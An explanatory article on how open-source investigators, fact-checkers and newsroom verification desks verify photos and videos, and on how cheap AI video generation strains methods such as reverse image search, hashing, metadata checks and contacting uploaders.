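# How open-source investigators verify footage, and what cheap fabrication does to their methods

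## What "verified" means and what kinds of false footage exist

Verifying footage means finding out whether a photo or video circulating online shows what people say it shows. Two overlapping groups do this work. Open-source investigators research events using publicly available material such as social media posts, maps and satellite images. Verification desks are teams in newsrooms and non-profits that check photos, videos and claims before anyone uses them. Much of what both groups check is user-generated content, meaning photos and videos from members of the public rather than from the organisation that publishes them. A verifier asks who recorded each item, where and when they recorded it, and what was in front of the camera.

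Many people know the practice as OSINT, short for open-source intelligence. Di Salvo (2026) notes in *Turning OSINV inside the machine* that journalists and civil society groups increasingly prefer "open-source investigation" because the older term sounds military.

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit that documents human rights abuses, calls a photo or video "verified" when its investigators have confirmed the location and date with a high degree of confidence. Sometimes they can also identify victims or perpetrators, but often they can't. CIR says its Afghan project may verify a video of an explosion in Kabul and still be unable to confirm how many people died or how the incident unfolded.

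The definition requires investigators to establish a scene's location and date, but not to show that a camera made the file. In practice, CIR's analysts do more than the definition requires. For example, they search for earlier copies of the picture and compare their findings with news reports and accounts from people on the ground. For most of the field's history, the gap in the definition hardly mattered. If a clip showed the right minaret, the right shop awnings and a fresh crater that also appeared in that week's satellite pictures, somebody had almost certainly filmed it there, because no forger would go to the trouble of faking all those details. A good location match was therefore also good evidence that the footage was authentic, but only because fakes took so much work to make, which is no longer true.

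### A field that grew up on real footage

The problem the first verifiers faced helps explain this definition. In late 2010 Storyful, a company in Dublin, was watching social media for newsworthy events. Then the Arab Spring began, and large amounts of video came out of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria as uprisings spread. Malachy Browne, who worked at Storyful then, recalls in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that newsrooms wanted this material but did not know how to trust it. Storyful developed checks that allowed them to trust it.

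Investigators developed the methods further during the civil war in Syria, where reporting in person had become too dangerous. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* credits the pioneering work to a handful of independent organisations, including Storyful, Bellingcat (a collective of online investigators), Airwars (which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes) and Syrian Archive (which preserves footage of the war). Large newsrooms formed teams later. Browne joined the *New York Times* in 2016 and co-founded its visual investigations team, and the BBC, CNN, the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and the *Financial Times* built their own.

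These investigators all learned the trade on phone video that was mostly genuine camera footage but often had a false caption, such as one that gave the wrong year or country.

### Event, recording and claim

Because footage is now easy to fabricate, verifiers have to check separately whether an event happened, whether a camera recorded the file at the scene, and whether the caption is true. They could once treat these more or less as one question.

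Suppose a grain warehouse in a port town burns down on a Tuesday night. The fire brigade logs the fire, and on Wednesday a satellite picture shows the blackened roof. That evening someone copies a daytime photo of the warehouse from a mapping site and uses an AI tool to turn it into twelve seconds of night video, with flames coming from the loading doors. The caption reads "Warehouse on the quay, burning last night". The warehouse did burn on Tuesday night, as the caption says, and an investigator can match the building to the map and the date to the fire brigade's log. The clip would pass a check of place and date alone, even though no camera recorded the footage.

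A fabricated clip of a real fire can still mislead anyone who uses it to learn more than that the fire happened. A real recording would be evidence of where the flames started, whether the doors were open and whether a man ran out carrying something. The fabricated clip may show all of this in convincing detail, but it is evidence of none of it. An arson inquiry that relied on it could accuse the wrong person.

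Other combinations of the three also occur. Most often, the recording is genuine and the caption is false. In other cases the event and the recording are both real, but the disputed part of the claim remains unresolved. Videos of the October 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, for example, could not show who was responsible. Given reports that someone has bombed a school, Browne likewise asks first whether it happened, and only then exactly what happened and who did it.

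### The types, in rising order of technical effort

The simplest method is to put a new caption on an old video, which needs no software. During Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, social media users passed off a clip of explosions as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. According to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, the clip shows a warehouse in the Chinese city of Tianjin in 2015, and other users had already presented it as footage from Ukraine in 2022. A video said to show a "burnt" American airbase in Saudi Arabia, with more than 180,000 views on Instagram, came from an Israeli strike on the Yemeni port of Hudaydah in 2024.

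*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of fact-checked images by researchers from Google and several fact-checking organisations, calls this context manipulation. It sorts cases by what the caption gets wrong: the date, the place, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances, as when a celebration is described as a riot. The researchers were surprised to find that most of these images had the false caption printed on the picture itself, so people could spread the claim by sharing the image, without typing anything.

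Passing off game footage as real takes slightly more work. A player of a realistic military simulator such as *Arma 3* records a night battle off the screen, perhaps adds blur and camera shake, and posts it as war. Nobody has altered the picture here either, and Dufour and colleagues' definition of false context covers false statements about an image's nature as well as its origin, so this still counts. But here a verifier has no original place or event to find.

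Edited pictures are another kind of false footage. Examples collected by Dufour and colleagues include a shark in a flooded subway station, an airliner with its lettering replaced, and a fabricated caption bar from a news broadcast. Inpainting is a way to edit with AI, in which the user marks part of a real picture and the software fills it with something new.

An altered satellite image from the Iran war shows why partial changes are hard to catch. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, shared a picture of heavy damage at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, found that it appeared to be based on a genuine satellite photo from February 2025. The location was correct, and most of the image would have matched the real base. The alteration was exposed because the same vehicles stood in the same positions in both pictures.

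The warehouse example used image-to-video generation, which invents movement from a still picture. That picture may be a real photo of a real place, so everything that helps an investigator find the location can be authentic while the incident is made up. Fully generated scenes need no source picture. *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) and its network of fact-checkers, lists AI videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of an eruption of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau. People probably posted these videos to earn money from the views.

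The newest generators turn a written description or a few stills into 15 to 30 seconds of video with matching sound. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 makes 30 seconds of 1080p video with audio in one pass and had taken first place in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to 罗's *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (2026), published in the *Shanghai Securities News* on 25 November. Kling 4.0, from October, reaches the same length, matches lip movements to speech in several languages and accepts up to ten stills as a guide, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, from early November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds and can change their background, lighting or weather. It costs $0.07 per second at 720p, 杨 reported in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布* (2026) for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

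So a fifteen-second fabrication costs about a dollar. It can also cost nothing, since free users can try some of the model's features in two other Google products, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). Users still complain of faces that change between shots and shop signs in garbled Chinese, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of four models. But the order from recaptioning to full generation now reflects the technology used, not how much work the forger does. Typing one sentence into a generator is easier than editing footage competently by hand, and not much harder than finding a suitable old clip.

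### What fact-checkers counted before 2023, and what they count now

Dufour and colleagues had 83 trained raters annotate 135,838 English-language fact-checks, ending data collection in November 2023. Among manipulated images, false context was the most common type at every point for which they had enough data, while edits and other changes to the image itself were the least common. AI-generated images made up a tiny share until the spring of 2023, then rose steeply, and were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits by the end of the study.

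According to the survey, false captions topped the old ranking because they are easy to produce and require no image work. If that is right, generators that make fabrication easy should change the ranking, and several counts are now available to test this.

The longest-running count comes from EDMO. Its staff send a monthly questionnaire to the fact-checking organisations in its network, an EDMO representative told the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). In December 2025 the share of fact-checks about AI-made or AI-altered content reached a record, according to EDMO (2026). A second count, ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, is automated. The service behind it gathers fact-checks from 30 organisations on six continents, according to ImageWhisperer's *What 392 Fact-Checks Tell Us About This Fortnight's Misinformation* (2026). A third, Science Feedback's *SIMODS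 Report 2* (2026), measures misinformation on the platforms themselves.

| Source | What it counts | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| EDMO, December 2025 | 1,605 fact-checking articles in Europe | 252 (16%) |
| EDMO, September 2026 | 1,525 fact-checking articles in Europe | 235 (15%) |
| ImageWhisperer, January to May 2026 | 3,876 fact-checked claims worldwide | 1,229 (32%) |
| Science Feedback, 2026 | Misinformation on YouTube | 19% |

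These figures are less comparable than they look, mainly because the first three include claims that involve no picture. Among claims about photos and video, ImageWhisperer lists 1,124 involving old or out-of-context media, 880 involving AI images, AI videos and deepfakes, and 243 involving other edited images and videos. That makes false context about half of the visual total, AI about two fifths, and conventional editing roughly a tenth. Software compiles this tally, so the exact split deserves some caution, but the gap between AI and conventional editing is too wide to be a sorting error. AI seems to have overtaken conventional editing, though false context is still more common than either.

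The flat line in EDMO's numbers is harder to interpret. The share of AI cases went from 16% in December 2025 to 15% in September 2026, with a dip in August, in a year when sound became standard in generated video and clips grew longer. The supply of AI fakes may have leveled off relative to other false content. But the share also partly reflects what fact-checkers choose to cover, since they can only write so many articles. Dufour and colleagues saw this in 2023, when a fake photo of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket drew a burst of separate fact-checks and interest in AI images then fell back.

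A worse problem, which no questionnaire can fix, is that a fabricated video enters these statistics only after somebody has recognised it as fabricated. Videos that fooled everybody are missing or are archived as real footage, and better generators should make that group larger. So all four figures are best read as minimums.

On a busy day, a verification desk has to deal with recycled and AI-generated footage at the same time. Kliszcz (2026) reported in *French protests spark wave of AI-generated and misleading posts* that when protests and riots spread through French cities in the autumn of 2026, AI-generated posts circulated alongside genuine footage of protests from earlier years. A search for earlier copies can expose the recycled clips, but it can't expose a scene generated that morning because no earlier copy exists.

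## How a verification desk works, from collection to publication

Suppose someone posts a forty-second phone video on Telegram that shows smoke rising behind a row of shops, with the caption "Bomb in Kabul this morning". An analyst at CIR who found the clip would take it through a six-step process that starts with collection on social media and ends with a public map and the reports that draw on it.

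CIR's researchers search X (formerly Twitter), Telegram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube by keyword, date and hashtag, and they watch accounts that often post relevant footage. The researcher who finds the Kabul clip starts with a quick reverse image search, using a frame of the video to look for earlier copies. If the same smoke appears in a YouTube video from 2019, the researchers reject the clip as evidence of a new event, whether a large news outlet or an account with a handful of followers posted it.

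### Archiving and hashing

CIR archives the clip before anyone has verified it, because it may soon be deleted. Platforms use AI to remove graphic videos, including some that could support a prosecution. As the clip enters the database, an automatic archiver adapted from a Bellingcat tool saves the video, the page's source code and a screenshot of the post to a secure server. This step requires no human judgement and fails mainly when the platform or the uploader deletes the clip first.

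The archiver also computes a hash of the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. CIR uses SHA3-512, whose output is 512 bits long, or 128 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit of the video changes about half of the output bits. There are roughly 10^154 possible strings, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that matches a given one. If the archived video still produces its original string ten years later, the file has not changed.

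CIR then posts the hash publicly on X. Otherwise a dishonest employee could alter the video, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one in the database, and no outsider could tell. The post also shows that the file existed by that date. The hash reveals nothing about the video's contents, so CIR can publish it even when publishing the footage would put someone in danger.

All this proves that the file has not changed since CIR archived it, but not that it was authentic when it arrived. If CIR archived the fabricated warehouse fire described earlier, the hash would still match. Bellingcat's archiving partner, Mnemonic, stores each hash apart from its file. In the Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes* (2023), Nick Waters, who led Bellingcat's work on Ukraine, says the hash proves that nobody tampered with the video while Mnemonic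 had custody of it. The timestamp has a similar limit, since a ten-year-old video archived today gets today's date.

A mismatched hash shows that a file has changed, but not how. The hash changes if someone paints a soldier out of the picture, but also if someone saves the video at lower quality. The archive also holds the platform's copy of the video, which may differ from the file on the phone. Social platforms and messaging apps can strip out metadata, the embedded details of time, place and device (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, *New evidence, new challenges*, 2026).

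Some apps start documenting footage before investigators collect it. *Lessons from and for Syria* (Bienfait, 2025) describes the eyeWitness to Atrocities app, which attaches the date, time and location to footage and stores it on a secure server. Bienfait works for the project. But McDermott and colleagues expect most important evidence to keep coming from ordinary phone cameras for many years.

### From analysis to the map

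Analysts now try to establish where and when someone filmed the Kabul clip. They match the shops and skyline to satellite images or street photos, and if a shadow is visible in daylight, they may work out the time. They also listen for accents and look at insignia. If the smoke hides everything recognisable, they may never verify the clip. Sometimes other footage helps. In an investigation of killings in Afghanistan's Panjshir Valley in 2022, CIR pieced together videos from several angles and linked one group of Taliban fighters to the execution of ten men.

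A senior investigator then reviews the work and checks whether publication could expose someone's identity or location. This review should be good at catching an analyst's mistakes, such as matching the shops to the wrong street. It offers less protection against a skilful fabrication, because the senior investigator is looking at the same footage and map as the analyst.

If the clip passes, CIR adds it to the project's public map. If there is a privacy risk, CIR publishes the entry without the footage or delays the entry by several months. CIR hopes journalists will use the maps as a starting point for their own reporting, so a mistake on a map can spread well beyond CIR.

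### A method built for court

Investigators who want their findings to stand up at trial need to do more. In 2022, Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, set up a joint Justice and Accountability Unit, which they kept separate from Bellingcat's journalism. That December they published the unit's manual, *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine*. It covers how investigators should search, keep records and write up their findings so that a defence lawyer can test their work. It doesn't teach geolocation or other verification techniques, which investigators are expected to know already.

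Investigators use a dedicated computer and switch on Hunchly, a browser tool that saves every page they visit. They log their search terms, including small variations, and explain any search whose purpose isn't obvious. They create new research accounts and train them with relevant searches. One investigator's new account showed mostly mainstream outlets such as the BBC for about a week before the algorithms began to suggest local Ukrainian and Russian posts.

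Investigators must also look for evidence against the obvious explanation. If a shell hit a school, they have to search for fighters, checkpoints or weapons stores nearby, and for signs that somebody else fired it. Their records can help the accused. For example, if two investigators agreed in a chat to ignore an inconvenient fact, prosecutors might have to disclose that chat to the defence.

Investigators record their findings in a standard incident assessment, using neutral language. They are told to write "a young male wearing jeans and a t-shirt" rather than "civilian", which is a legal term as well as a description. They don't try to count the dead or assign formal confidence grades. Waters told the Reuters Institute that they also don't interview witnesses, because they aren't trained to and could contaminate the testimony.

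Bellingcat and GLAN separate two accusations that a defence lawyer might make about a video. Bellingcat can use the preservation record to respond to a claim that somebody altered the video after Bellingcat found it, but if the lawyer says it was already doctored, an expert witness would have to show that it was authentic at that point. So even this careful procedure, like CIR's, depends on visual analysis to catch a fabrication.

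The two organisations tested an earlier draft in a mock hearing under English law in February and March 2021. According to GLAN's *Open-Source Evidence & the Laws of War*, the evidence was an online video of the aftermath of a Saudi-led coalition airstrike in Yemen and the impact of a second attack. Joanna Korner, now a judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC), presided. The hearing indicated that English courts could admit such evidence, which is encouraging, but admission only means that the court may consider the video. Because the hearing took place in 2021, it also could not test how well the method works when fake video is easy to generate.

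Bellingcat and GLAN warn that the method is expensive, that investigators need time to work "quite slowly", and that it may not suit organisations with a lot of material to get through. Their Justice & Accountability Unit published its report on cluster munitions in Kharkiv in 2025, based on 32 in-depth investigations of incidents from early 2022. The unit wrote a separate methodology for more than 240 incidents connected with the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam, according to Bellingcat and GLAN's *The Justice & Accountability Unit*. The unit closed in July 2025 while it was still updating the manual, and in August 2026 Bellingcat and GLAN's *Methodology* page still offered the 2022 edition.

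### The Berkeley Protocol

The manual applies the principles of the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. The Protocol gives general guidance, and each organisation has to write its own procedures. Fortuna (2025), in *Berkeley Protocol*, lists the Protocol's six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. CIR's steps follow much the same order, with preservation before verification, but continue to publication.

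No revised edition has appeared, though one may be needed. The *Call for Feedback* from UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and InterJust asks investigators where the Protocol falls short and where they most need guidance on using AI. The two organisations promise to use the answers for "future guidance", which could mean a new edition or something more modest.

PITG's blog post *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need their own protocol. Journalists do face different rules. They are often not allowed to disguise who they are online, while human rights researchers may use invented identities, as *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* explains. The Bellingcat and GLAN manual tells investigators to create such identities.

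### What courts have accepted

The ICC has no fixed checklist for digital evidence. In the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, its judges refused to admit a video because the prosecution could not say when it was filmed, Bienfait reports. In the 2024 *Al Hassan* judgment, about crimes in Mali, the judges relied, over the defence's objections, on videos that nobody had formally authenticated. McDermott and colleagues list the reasons: a witness recognised some of the locations, a geolocation expert identified the same ones, another expert used metadata to show when the files were last modified, and other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes.

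The court examined social media evidence in more depth in July 2025, when it convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic. The case included about 943 items of Facebook-related evidence (Irving and Rewald, *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, 2025). The judges gave Facebook exchanges little weight unless a participant, or someone else who knew about the contents, testified about them. But they refused to presume that all such material was unreliable just because people post falsehoods on Facebook, and they dismissed unsupported allegations of tampering as speculation.

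National courts have their own requirements. Bienfait notes that Dutch prosecutors must supply a police officer's signed statement on how investigators collected and preserved the material. In one Swedish case, the national forensic centre examined images from Facebook and concluded that nobody had manipulated them.

McDermott and colleagues interviewed twelve current and former ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025 and found them fairly relaxed about AI fakes. The judges trusted lawyers not to submit evidence they knew to be fake, and to challenge anything suspicious from the other side. One judge thought it inefficient to demand technical proof for videos that neither side disputes. This approach is reasonable when fakes are rare, but a fabrication good enough to fool both sides could enter the evidence unexamined.

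The interviewers reassured one judge that a very convincing fake of the sort of video seen in these trials would be "rather difficult" to create. That was fair at the time, but it is a weak basis for confidence now that video is so cheap to generate. In June 2026, McDermott still said that "manipulation has always been around" in a podcast that accompanied *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026). She is right that courts have long experience with forgery, but judges in national prosecutions of international crimes have had little practice deciding whether footage is authentic, because defendants have disputed its relevance much more often.

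### Publishing within hours

A breaking-news desk can't delay publication until a trial or next week's satellite picture. The BBC launched BBC Verify in May 2023 with about 60 journalists, shortly after a video appeared to show two drones crashing into a Kremlin dome, according to the BBC's *Explaining the 'how'*. The desk now publishes many checks as timestamped entries on a live page. At 17:50 on 2 June 2025, for example, it reported that people were wrongly linking a graphic video to an aid distribution site in Gaza. The same day, it explained how it had used satellite maps and reverse image search to verify footage of Ukrainian drone strikes on Russia.

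These are largely the same checks that CIR uses, but the desk often has less supporting evidence when it has to decide. An investigator working on a two-year-old attack can compare dozens of videos, hospital records and a clear satellite image, while a journalist on deadline may have only one clip and an uploader who isn't answering.

In May 2012, during reports of a massacre in the Syrian town of Houla, the BBC published a photo that had been taken in Iraq in 2003. Its staff had found the photo, which showed shrouded bodies in rows, on Twitter, apparently from Syrian activists, according to Nieman Reports. The photographer, Marco Di Lauro, recognised it on the BBC's website.

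### Letting readers check the work

Di Lauro could correct the BBC because he happened to know the picture. Desks that publish their methods give many more people a chance to find mistakes. If a desk publishes the Kabul clip's coordinates and marks the matching shops on a satellite image, rather than writing only that it has "verified" the clip, someone who lives nearby can point out that the pharmacy closed two years ago. GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, advises researchers to show their working and the origin of their data so that anybody can replicate the method. The BBC also publishes its methods because audiences said they would trust its reporting more if they could see how it was made.

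Replication, though, catches careless work better than it catches a weakness in the method. If a forger animates a real photo of a street, readers who repeat the location match will all get the same correct location, even though the event never happened.

Publishing the method also has drawbacks. A link or a camera position can identify the person who filmed, so CIR holds some footage back. The public version of the Bellingcat and GLAN manual leaves out most investigators' names, some details of their research accounts and the paid satellite services they use. As a result, outsiders are least able to check the footage that was most dangerous to record. Explanations also take time to write, and forgers can learn from them. When BBC Verify explained how parked vehicles revealed that the satellite image of the US base in Bahrain had been altered, it also showed forgers that they need to change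 the vehicles' positions.

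## Tracing a recording to its first copy and its maker

Like CIR, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact begins checking every photo and video by searching for older copies. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) explains that the oldest copy often leads to the original source. An investigator then tries to find the person who filmed the footage.

### Finding the oldest copy

A reverse image search engine compares a picture's visual features with those of images it has indexed, then lists pages that carry the same picture or similar ones. Most engines accept stills but not whole videos, so investigators first extract key frames, stills from different moments in the clip. The Verification Plugin, a browser extension with more than 140,000 users, includes a tool for this. The plugin also compares images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have exposed, as Milner, Foster and colleagues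 (2026) explain in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*.

Investigators run the frames through several search engines, because Google, Bing, Yandex and TinEye have different strengths. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that these searches cover only the public internet. A clip that has circulated only in private WhatsApp groups won't turn up. Editing a picture can also hide a match, a weakness that Frick, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined in *Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media*.

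The investigator then sorts the copies by date and opens the oldest. It may still not be the first, because people download videos and upload them to their own accounts. Journalists call such a copy a "scrape". After the 2013 chemical attack on East Ghouta in Syria, the US Senate Intelligence Committee released 13 videos it had used as evidence. Several came from a YouTube channel that regularly republished other people's footage, according to the Verification Handbook's *Verifying User-Generated Content*.

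An investigator can refute a caption with any copy that predates the supposed event, even if it isn't the first. In March 2026, social media users shared a video of a missile strike in which an Israeli man supposedly shouted that a military airport was gone. PolitiFact's *These videos don't show US strikes in Iran* traced it to an October 2024 X post by an Israeli television correspondent, so it could not have been filmed in 2026, whatever the accents or skyline might suggest. Investigators can often also learn from the original post what the footage really shows. AAP's *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* found that a crowd of "fleeing Israelis" dragging bags across a field were people arriving at a French music festival, one of whom had posted the footage on TikTok.

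Someone who only skims the results can still be misled. In *From Verification to Amplification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 95 misleading images from American fact-checks published in August and September 2024. They searched for each image on seven days over about two weeks and collected 34,486 results. On the pages that list exact matches, 37% of the results repeated the false claim and 28% debunked it.

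The AI-generated images in this study produced better results pages, on average, than real photos with false captions. But fact-checkers had already exposed all 95 images, so there was usually a debunking article to find. A newsroom checking a clip on the morning it appears has no such article. The study probably also understates how useful the search is to professionals. Lin and colleagues counted a result as relevant only if it dealt with the same issue as the fact-check, so an old news story with the photo's true caption would probably have counted as irrelevant, even though a verifier would be very glad to find it.

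### Asking who filmed it

Investigators next examine the account that posted the oldest copy, reading its earlier posts and searching for the same name elsewhere. First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide* (2015) counts it in an uploader's favour if earlier posts explain why the uploader was at the location, such as a holiday or a job nearby.

Investigators then contact the person who shared the footage. In training notes from PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster, the first question is always "did you film this?" Often the answer is no, because the person was only passing the picture on. If the answer is yes, *Verifying Images*, a handbook chapter by Barot based on work at the BBC, suggests asking who they are, where they are, when they got there, what they can see and why they are there. In the BBC's experience, people who were at the scene describe what is in front of them, often in the present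 tense, so vague answers call for caution.

Barot also advises asking for other pictures, since people rarely take just one at a newsworthy event. World Press Photo's *Verification process* similarly requires photographers who reach the later rounds of its 2026 contest to supply a raw file, which holds the camera's unprocessed data, or the original JPEG along with the three frames before it and the three after.

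Reuters followed most of this procedure with a video of a mudslide that appeared online after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Ishikawa, Japan. According to Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success*, its journalists spoke to the person who had filmed the video and obtained the original file. The file's coordinates matched the filming location, the buildings and hills matched Google Street View, and a satellite image from the next day showed the mudslide.

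An honest uploader can still misunderstand what they filmed. The Associated Press therefore verifies the uploader separately from the events in the footage, according to the Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*.

### What the original file adds

Cameras and phones write metadata into each file. In a photo this is usually EXIF data, a standard set of fields for the camera model, the time, the image size and, if the phone's location setting is on, the GPS coordinates. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) notes that metadata can also include the name of the device's owner. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found about 102,000 images with GPS fields in a large collection of web images, as well as many full names in the fields for owners and artists.

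Footage from social media has usually lost most of its original metadata. When the photo standards body IPTC tested Facebook in 2019, the site kept a few EXIF fields about rights and deleted the others, according to IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*. Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source* explains that YouTube makes new versions of each video and discards the file it received, so a download is a copy of one of YouTube's versions. WhatsApp strips metadata from photos sent in the normal way, but not from photos attached as documents, according to Amnesty International's Citizen Evidence Lab. Investigators therefore ask for the original file and explain how to send it.

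Even the original file proves little by itself. With a free program such as ExifTool, anyone can give a photo a new date, camera model and location in seconds, although signed metadata is designed to expose such changes. Metadata is most useful for catching careless lies, such as when a photo said to be from this morning has last year's date. Even then the explanation may be innocent, since some people never set their camera's clock. Investigators can infer almost nothing from missing metadata.

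### When the search finds nothing

The OSINTion's *OSINT Techniques for Verifying AI-Generated Media* warns that practitioners can misread the lack of results when they search for newly generated material. The mistake is understandable, because finding no results used to be a good sign.

Suppose a desk receives 100 clips, of which 50 are new and real and 50 are recycled, and it identifies 40 of the recycled ones by searching for earlier copies. Of the 60 clips left, 50 are real, so a clip that passes the search has an 83% chance of being real, up from 50%. Now suppose half of the false clips are freshly generated. The search exposes 20 of the 25 recycled clips and none of the generated ones. That leaves 80 clips, of which 50, or about 63%, are real. If all the false clips were freshly generated, the chance would stay at 50%.

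Searching for earlier copies is still worthwhile, partly because generated clips get recycled too. After American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a video of a mushroom cloud over a city reached millions of people. DW's *Viral US Iran strikes videos are fake or old* (2025) found copies from several days before the strikes, some with a caption about an Iranian missile hitting Israel. The earliest known copy came from an account whose description said all its content was AI-generated.

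### The traces that makers leave

Many fact-checks of AI video now depend on finding a copy that was labelled as AI. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, traced a clip of protesters in Iran to a TikTok account where the clip and similar videos all had AI labels. The label tends to disappear when people download the video and post it again. A fact-checker can find a labelled copy without learning who made the clip. *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, found labelled copies going back to March 2026 but did not find the original creator.

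In September 2026 the same site checked a harder case, a ten-second video that appeared to show Elon Musk watching a portal at SpaceX. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Secretly Recorded Footage Shows Elon Musk Observing A Portal At SpaceX* (2026), the TikTok account @timeabyss had posted it on 18 August without an AI label. Four detection tools produced no conclusive evidence of AI, so the fact-checker examined the account.

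The TikTok account that posted the portal video had only one other public video, which showed an alien at SpaceX. Its profile linked to a YouTube channel that had neither clip, but a second YouTube channel with a similar name and the same profile picture as the TikTok account had both. That channel had posted the alien clip a day before the portal clip, and the alien clip had a "Made with AI" label. The two clips had very similar framing, lighting and scale. A Facebook account called 730wavy had also posted both clips on the same two days, with similar captions. Each account's copies had its own watermark and no sign of a removed one, which suggested that all three accounts had access to the unmarked originals. Lead Stories linked the portal video to a creator of AI-generated videos and music and rated it fake.

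The conclusion is surely right, but it is convincing partly because of what the clip shows. The label was on the alien clip, and Lead Stories couldn't tell who had added it. If the same accounts had posted a ten-second video of a car crash, their history would have justified little more than suspicion.

An account that posts AI videos can also post real ones. In December 2025 an Instagram user published four clips that supposedly showed Israeli missiles hitting Iranian bases. Misbar's *Scenes Do Not Show Israeli Attack on Iranian Sites* (2025) followed a watermark to the account and found that it specialised in AI content. Three of the clips were AI-generated. Schenk's *AI Videos Of Iranian Bases Hit By Israeli Missiles Are NOT Real* found that the fourth came from an Iranian television station, and the other three seem to have imitated it.

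Links between accounts can also expose a larger operation. In November 2025, BBC Verify traced a surge of AI videos of supposed war victims in Sudan to two TikTok accounts that appeared to be coordinated (Copeland, *Battle for control in Sudan and how we track the polls*). TikTok deleted both accounts after the BBC's report.

When a forger uses image-to-video generation, a search may find the photo they started from. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Of Elon Musk And Family Walking Together Was AI-Generated*, matched the start of a video from July 2026 to a photo that a Washington freelancer had posted in February 2025. Other press photos taken the same day confirmed that two women had been walking behind Musk. In the video, both vanish within four seconds. Investigators have to interpret such a match carefully, because a real photo of the same people in the same clothes can seem to confirm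 that the video is real. An older photo also raised doubts about a widely published clip of an explosion at Tehran's Evin prison.

Sometimes the maker admits the fabrication. One man who had made a fake photo told the news agency AFP that he was shocked by how many people shared it and had added "AI generated" to his post, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI's blind spot*. But Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, got no reply when it asked the creator of a war video with an AI label whether all of it was generated.

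Almost all these makers either disclosed their use of AI somewhere or started from a photo that anyone could find. The cases show that tracing works on people who want views or don't try to hide what they did, but not how often it fails against people who do try to hide it.

### A forger who answers questions

Suppose a desk writes to the person who posted the generated warehouse fire. The forger can use a language model to answer all five of Barot's questions as if from the scene, describing smoke and sirens and giving a plausible reason for being on the quay. When the desk asks for more pictures, the forger generates three from other angles. When it asks for the original file, the forger writes a phone model, Tuesday's date and the right coordinates into the metadata. The account is two years old and full of harbour photos because the forger either bought it or has spent those two years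 filling it with generated pictures.

The desk now has four reassuring results, but they all come from one person and could be part of the same lie. Reuters had stronger evidence for the mudslide because the uploader had no control over Street View or the satellite.

The requests are still worth making, though some are more useful than others. Extra angles give the forger more chances to make a mistake, because every door and drainpipe has to match in every picture. That protection will shrink as generators improve. A live video call is harder to prepare for if the journalist chooses what the camera should show, though it proves only that the person is on the quay now. A long account history takes time or money to fake, but a forger can reuse it for many videos. Searching for a template photo fails if the forger takes a new photo of the warehouse and never publishes it, and investigators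 won't find links between accounts if the forger keeps them separate.

The best protection is probably a relationship that began before the event. A news desk that has worked with a local journalist for five years knows that person through many earlier stories that others could check. But such contacts are scarce, and they are rarely the people closest to the event.

### When the uploader is out of reach

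During Iran's protests in January 2026, the authorities shut down the internet and phone services almost completely, and international calls got through only intermittently. Videos still got out of the country, but journalists often couldn't reach the people who had filmed them or find other footage to compare them with. One of the most popular videos was easy to trace. It showed a night march lit by thousands of phones, and a woman on Instagram said she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her. DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026) reports that her post had more than 60 million views. She could safely say publicly that she had made the video, but a person who had filmed a real march risked arrest or worse by coming forward.

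Contacting a source can endanger them. A message from a foreign newsroom may incriminate the person who receives it, and an original file may contain their name and home coordinates. Barot tells journalists to check first that the person is safe to talk. Asking for footage from another angle could also send someone back into the street. The Associated Press tells its staff never to ask members of the public to put themselves in danger, according to *Why Associated Press is focusing on UGC standards and safety*.

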